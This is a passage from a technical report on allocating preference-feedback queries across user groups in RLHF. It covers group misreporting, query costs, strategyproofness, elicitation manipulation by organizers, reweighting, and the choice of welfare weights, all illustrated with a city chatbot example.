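For ε = 0.05 and θ = 1, d must lie between about 3M and 45, so at most 14 groups can meet the condition. For ε = 0.01, about 100 groups can meet it. For linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, θ grows as √d. If we again ignore constants, the condition then allows only two groups at ε = 0.05.

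Noise makes this result less useful for preferences. When the reward gap is 1, even a perfect model of a group mispredicts 27% of the group's answers. With ν = 0.27, three groups, θ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the term containing d is about 810d, compared with 400d when the learner chooses only the group.

The savings are much larger if every group has its own error-free classifier, even if the groups disagree. The learner can then train a classifier for each group separately, use these classifiers to label more examples without asking anyone, and fit one shared classifier to those examples. The number of labels is about M · d · θ · log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only about 50% more labels, instead of 25 times as many. With noisy answers, the same approach guarantees only that the worst-group error is at most three times the lowest achievable one, plus ε. If the lowest achievable error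 is 27%, that limit is above 80%, which is worse than guessing.

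## What stands in the way of using these methods?

The guarantees compared above assume that everyone's group is known, every answer costs the same and all replies are honest. A city dealing with real people can't be certain of any of this. It also has to decide how much each group's welfare should count, which no algorithm can settle.

### Knowing who belongs to which group

Zhong and colleagues assume that the learner observes each person's group and that the groups persist over time. In practice, people may misreport their group. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, falsely claim the demographic traits that a task requires. Active allocation could give workers more reason to misreport, because a group that gets more questions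 also gets more paid work.

A few false claims of group membership can change the decision. Suppose some long-time residents pose as newcomers, and the city averages over everyone who claims to be a newcomer. Residents value short answers at 0.90 and newcomers value them at 0.20, while both value step-by-step answers at 0.60. If residents make up more than about 12% of the claimed newcomers, short answers score higher than step-by-step answers under Nash welfare, and collecting more responses from the same pool won't correct this.

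It may be better to spend the money on checking membership than on collecting more answers. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (Opocher, 2026) studies this trade-off for policies that target people by a trait measured with error. In a cash-transfer trial in rural India, five people ranked each entrepreneur's business skill. Opocher estimates that, for limited budgets, two rankers and a larger sample would have been better. The study concerns the effects of cash, not preferences, but the city faces a similar trade-off. More answers reduce sampling error but not labelling error, so checks become more valuable as the budget grows.

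People also move between groups, as when newcomers become long-time residents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of data that reveal sensitive traits such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. People who refuse consent drop out of the data, and their tastes may differ from those of people who agree. MaxMin-RLHF avoids group labels by clustering people according to their answers, but a recruiter cannot look for members of a cluster if their membership is unknown until they answer.

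Overlapping traits multiply the number of groups. K yes-or-no traits create up to 2^K intersections, so ten traits can create 1,024, and the city's 3,000 comparisons would average fewer than three for each. Even a large project soon runs out of people. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) selected 100 survey respondents per country to match the national mix of sex, age and education. Two sexes, four age bands and three education levels make 24 cells, with about four people in each on average. Such a sample may represent a country, but four people are too few to show much about what the members of one cell want.

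The learner can instead treat the K traits as overlapping groups, as Brodkey and colleagues do, so that one answer counts for several groups. But group averages can hide badly served intersections. Suppose two traits divide users into four equally sized intersections, and a policy is worth 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 to them. The average on both sides of each trait is 0.5, although half the users get only 0.2. To detect this, the city has to sample the intersections, so it must decide in advance which ones matter most.

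### The cost of finding people

Neyman's rule equalizes how much one more answer from each group would lower the variance, so it assumes that every answer costs the same. If an answer from group g costs c_g, a city with a fixed amount of money should instead equalize the reduction per dollar, w_g²σ_g²/(c_g n_g²), which gives

n_g proportional to w_g σ_g / √c_g

If one group's answers become four times as expensive, the best plan therefore buys half as many from that group relative to the others, and spends twice as much on it relative to the others. Suppose all three groups have the same sensitivity and noise, answers from newcomers cost $4 each, other answers cost $1, and the city has $3,000. The best plan buys 375 answers from newcomers and 750 from each of the other groups. Buying 500 answers from each group or spending $1,000 on each would raise the variance by 12.5%.

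A group with expensive queries can still warrant many of them if the welfare estimate is sensitive to that group's responses. With equal noise across groups, the best way to estimate the Nash welfare of short answers is to send newcomers 66% of the queries if prices are equal, and still 50% if theirs cost four times as much. A learner that has to certify its choice with confidence bounds should react more strongly to prices. Its best n_g is proportional to (w_g σ_g / c_g)^(2/3), so a fourfold price cuts a group's number of queries relative to other groups by 60%.

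Often the main expense is finding a person, and further questions to that person are cheap. By the standard formula for two-stage sampling, the best number of questions per person is

√( (cost of recruiting / cost of one answer) × (variance within people / variance between people) )

If recruiting a person costs 25 times as much as getting one answer, and answers vary four times as much within people as between them, the city should ask each person ten questions.

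Existing preference datasets show how hard it is to reach small groups. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators, according to *MixDPO* (2026), and Agarwal and colleagues report that they come from 75 countries. But over 40% are from the United States or the United Kingdom, so the other countries have only about a dozen each on average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a later dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons and balances age, gender and ethnicity, but covers only five countries.

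Some groups may be impossible to recruit at any price. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, at $8 an hour. They had planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific had too few participants there.

One study took its training data from an existing survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, conducted mostly through face-to-face interviews. AI models converted the answers of 2,000 respondents from 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. The conversion lost some information. In a test with five countries, a classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the artificial comparisons. The AI-predicted labels also contain errors, and the comparisons can't be counted as independent answers because they come from only 2,000 people.

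### Strategic answers

Welfare functions that protect badly served groups also give people a reason to appear badly served. Under egalitarian welfare, the city would choose step-by-step answers, because even business owners, the group that values them least, value them at 0.50. Business owners would prefer full legal detail, which they value at 0.95. If they answer as though step-by-step answers were worth only 0.25 to them, the city would choose full legal detail, whose lowest value for any group is 0.30. Business owners would gain 0.45, while true egalitarian welfare would fall from 0.50 to 0.30. The lie would be hard to detect because, with a single prompt, business owners would favour full legal detail over step-by-step answers 67% of the time instead of 61%.

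Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can gain from such lies under both Zhong and colleagues' method and MaxMin-RLHF. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In one example, response A scores 1/2 on each of two features, while B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One person cares only about the first feature and another only about the second, so A's total reward is 1 and B's is 3/4. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, A's reported total falls to 1/2. B then wins, and the liar's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In the worst case, one liar can cause the loss of almost all the available welfare.

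Preventing this can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however many answers it collects. They turn the problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. If each of the city's three groups acted as a single voter, the limit would be a third.

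Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two strategyproof rules. One follows the preferences of one person drawn at random, and the other holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face. Exaggeration doesn't help under either rule, because neither uses information about how strongly people feel. Without that information, the rules cannot weigh a large loss for newcomers against a small gain for residents.

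Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. They estimate each person's reward weights, take the median weight for every feature, and choose a cautious policy based on these medians. Someone whose weight is already above the median cannot move it by claiming an even higher one. If policies can adjust each feature independently, the most that anyone can gain by lying is of order κ√(d/n), for d features and n answers per person. The loss in average welfare is at most of order

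√(d/k) + k · C* · √(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where C* measures how well the data cover the best policy. More answers do not reduce the first term, so the method needs many people. With three groups and three features, that term is already 1.

The factor κ depends on how well a person's comparisons cover every policy, including bad ones. Active allocation saves queries by ignoring bad policies, so it could weaken this protection against lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only comparisons fixed in advance, so they do not study this conflict.

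Hao and Duan cover adaptive querying, but only for questions with a correct answer. In each round, their learner asks one worker for a forecast, such as the chance that a road is congested, and later checks it against the facts. A poorly chosen penalty for errors can reward misreporting. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the road is congested and 0 if not, and a forecast earns a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes that congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from saying so and 0.6 from claiming 80%. Hao and Duan base the penalty on the squared error, which makes honesty the best strategy. They prove that the loss compared with always asking the most accurate worker grows only as √T over T rounds. The method does not work for tastes, because no later event shows whether newcomers prefer short answers.

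Adaptive questions can also create new reasons to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm show this in *Vote Elicitation* with a small election. Two voters approve or reject alternatives A, B and C. The alternative with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties. The first voter is equally likely to approve A and B or B and C. The second values A at 1, B at 3/4 and C at 0, and an honest vote approves A and B. If neither voter knows anything about the other's vote, the second expects 0.81 from voting honestly and 0.79 from approving only A. But if the order of the questions reveals that the first voter approved A, the second can reject B and get 1 instead of 0.875.

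Their remedy makes each person's next question depend only on that person's earlier answers, though other people's answers may still determine whether the learner asks it. The incentives are then the same as in a full vote, provided that people learn nothing else and the outcome matches that of a full vote. A learner with noisy answers and a limited budget cannot guarantee that match. The restriction also rules out many useful questions. So neither this result nor Hao and Duan's covers active allocation for welfare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the choice of whom to sample among the design decisions that must withstand manipulation.

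Payments could help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which bases each person's payment on how their answer relates to other people's. This encourages honesty when nobody can check the truth, but the payment would have to outweigh a person's interest in the final policy.

People can give misleading answers without lying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without a settled opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating some questions would help the city find such answers, but discarding everyone who is inconsistent could remove more people from one group than from another.

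### Who chooses the questions

Whoever chooses the questions can influence the result, even if everyone is honest. Dey (2017), in *Manipulative Elicitation*, shows this for Lu and Boutilier's method, which picks the alternative with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the winner. Suppose 99 of 100 voters have X as their first choice, one has W, and the alternative with the most first choices should win. The organizer asks only for comparisons between W and the alternatives that each voter ranks below it. The answers prove that W has one first choice, so W can be at most 98 votes behind. They don't prove that X has any, so X could be 100 votes behind, and the method therefore picks W.

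Dey proves that the same trick works for many common voting rules. An organizer can use it to make any alternative win unless that alternative's true score is the lowest possible, and it is easy to work out which questions to ask. The organizer has to know the voters' rankings in advance, but a developer with accurate AI predictions could come close to knowing them.

As a defence, Dey requires a minimum number of voters to compare each pair. Finding a successful manipulation then becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This gives little protection in small elections. With three groups and three policies, there are nine combinations of a group and a pair of policies, so an organizer could check all 512 ways of choosing which to ask about.

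Choosing questions can be hard for an honest learner too. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the smallest set of voters whose ballots settle an election is NP-complete for the Borda rule and several others, even when all the ballots are known. Walsh (2009), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, shows that deciding when to stop can be easier if the learner finishes questioning one voter before starting on the next.

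Pessimistic learners have a similar weakness. Suppose the city has measured short answers almost perfectly but has asked so little about step-by-step answers that each group's lower bound is 0.15 below the true value. The worst-case Nash welfare is then 0.414 for step-by-step answers and 0.501 for short answers, so the learner chooses short answers even though step-by-step answers are better.

The responses people choose between can bias the result even when no one intends to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models, which mostly reflected secular and individualistic values. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that reflected traditional values, so most sets gave people with those values no way to show their preference. When the researchers prompted a model to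 write four responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

The city could reduce these risks by publishing its selection rule before it starts, setting a minimum number of comparisons for every group and pair, and letting outsiders rerun the analysis.

### Training on unbalanced data

Active allocation deliberately collects more answers from some groups than from others. This matters most when a developer pools the answers to train one model, because groups with more answers then have more influence on it. The usual correction is to weight each answer by its group's intended share divided by the group's actual share.

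Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 answers come from newcomers and 500 from each of the other two groups, and all groups should count equally. Each newcomer's answer then gets a weight of 1/2 and every other answer a weight of 2. This correction reduces precision, because the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) falls from 3,000 to 2,000.

Prompts may also need weights, even within one group. A model that is only roughly right fits best where it has the most data. If the learner asks mostly about export permits, the model may predict preferences badly on the questions that newcomers ask every day. Weighting prompts by how often users send them reduces this problem.

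Simple averages can also be biased when early answers determine how many more the learner collects. Suppose half of all newcomers are satisfied with a policy, and the learner asks one newcomer, then a second only if the first is dissatisfied. The average is 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too high because the learner collects more data only after a bad first result, so it never corrects a first result that is too good.

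Larger batches reduce the bias. If the learner starts with answers from 100 people and collects another 100 only when fewer than half of those people are satisfied, the bias is about one percentage point. Directing questions to groups that look badly served tends to make groups look better served than they are. Continuing to test only the policies that look good makes policies look worse than they are.

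If the learner chooses queries at random with known probabilities, it can remove this bias by dividing each answer's weight by the probability that its query was asked. But an answer to a query with a 1% chance of being asked gets a weight of 100, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. A simpler safeguard is to reserve some queries for uniform collection and use only those for the final check. Reserving 300 of the city's 3,000 comparisons would give 100 per group, enough to estimate a satisfaction rate to within about 10 percentage points.

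### Who sets the welfare weights?

Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given, but someone has to choose them. The table shows the best policy for the city under three sets of weights. In the last row, the city splits business owners into two groups, shop owners and restaurant owners, with identical preferences.

| Weights | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
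| Equal for each group | Short answers | Step-by-step answers | Step-by-step answers |
| By population (70%, 10%, 20%) | Short answers | Short answers | Step-by-step answers |
| Equal, with business owners split | Full legal detail | Full legal detail | Step-by-step answers |

The main argument for population weights is that they count every person equally. The result also does not depend on how the city draws boundaries between groups with the same preferences. However, under these weights a large majority can outvote a small group on every issue.

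Equal weights protect small groups and suit communities that have a claim to be heard as communities, such as speakers of different official languages. But they also make each newcomer count seven times as much as each long-time resident. As the last row shows, an interest group can also gain influence by getting the city to split it in two.

Giving priority to the worst-off rests on the idea that a gain matters more to people who have less. Egalitarian welfare also gives the same result in all three rows. However, under this measure, a policy worth 0.51 to everyone would rank above step-by-step answers, which are worth 0.60 to residents and newcomers and 0.50 to business owners.

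Wojtowicz and colleagues defend weighted sums with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and its premises can be disputed. In the earlier example with two halves of a population, someone might think a coin toss between A and C is fairer than choosing either one. That person has to reject a premise, because no weighted sum ranks the toss above both.

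A developer can set the weights but has no mandate from the people affected. In a city, the elected council has a better claim to set them, because it already decides how to divide public services and voters can remove it. But many newcomers may not be allowed to vote, so a panel of users chosen at random from every group could propose the weights, or a minimum value for each group, for the council to approve. Groups should not set their own weights, since each would have a reason to ask for more weight.

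The group weights have to be chosen before data collection because they also determine whom to ask. If noise and prices are equal across groups, estimating the Nash welfare of short answers should involve sending newcomers 66% of the queries under equal weights, but 32% under population weights.
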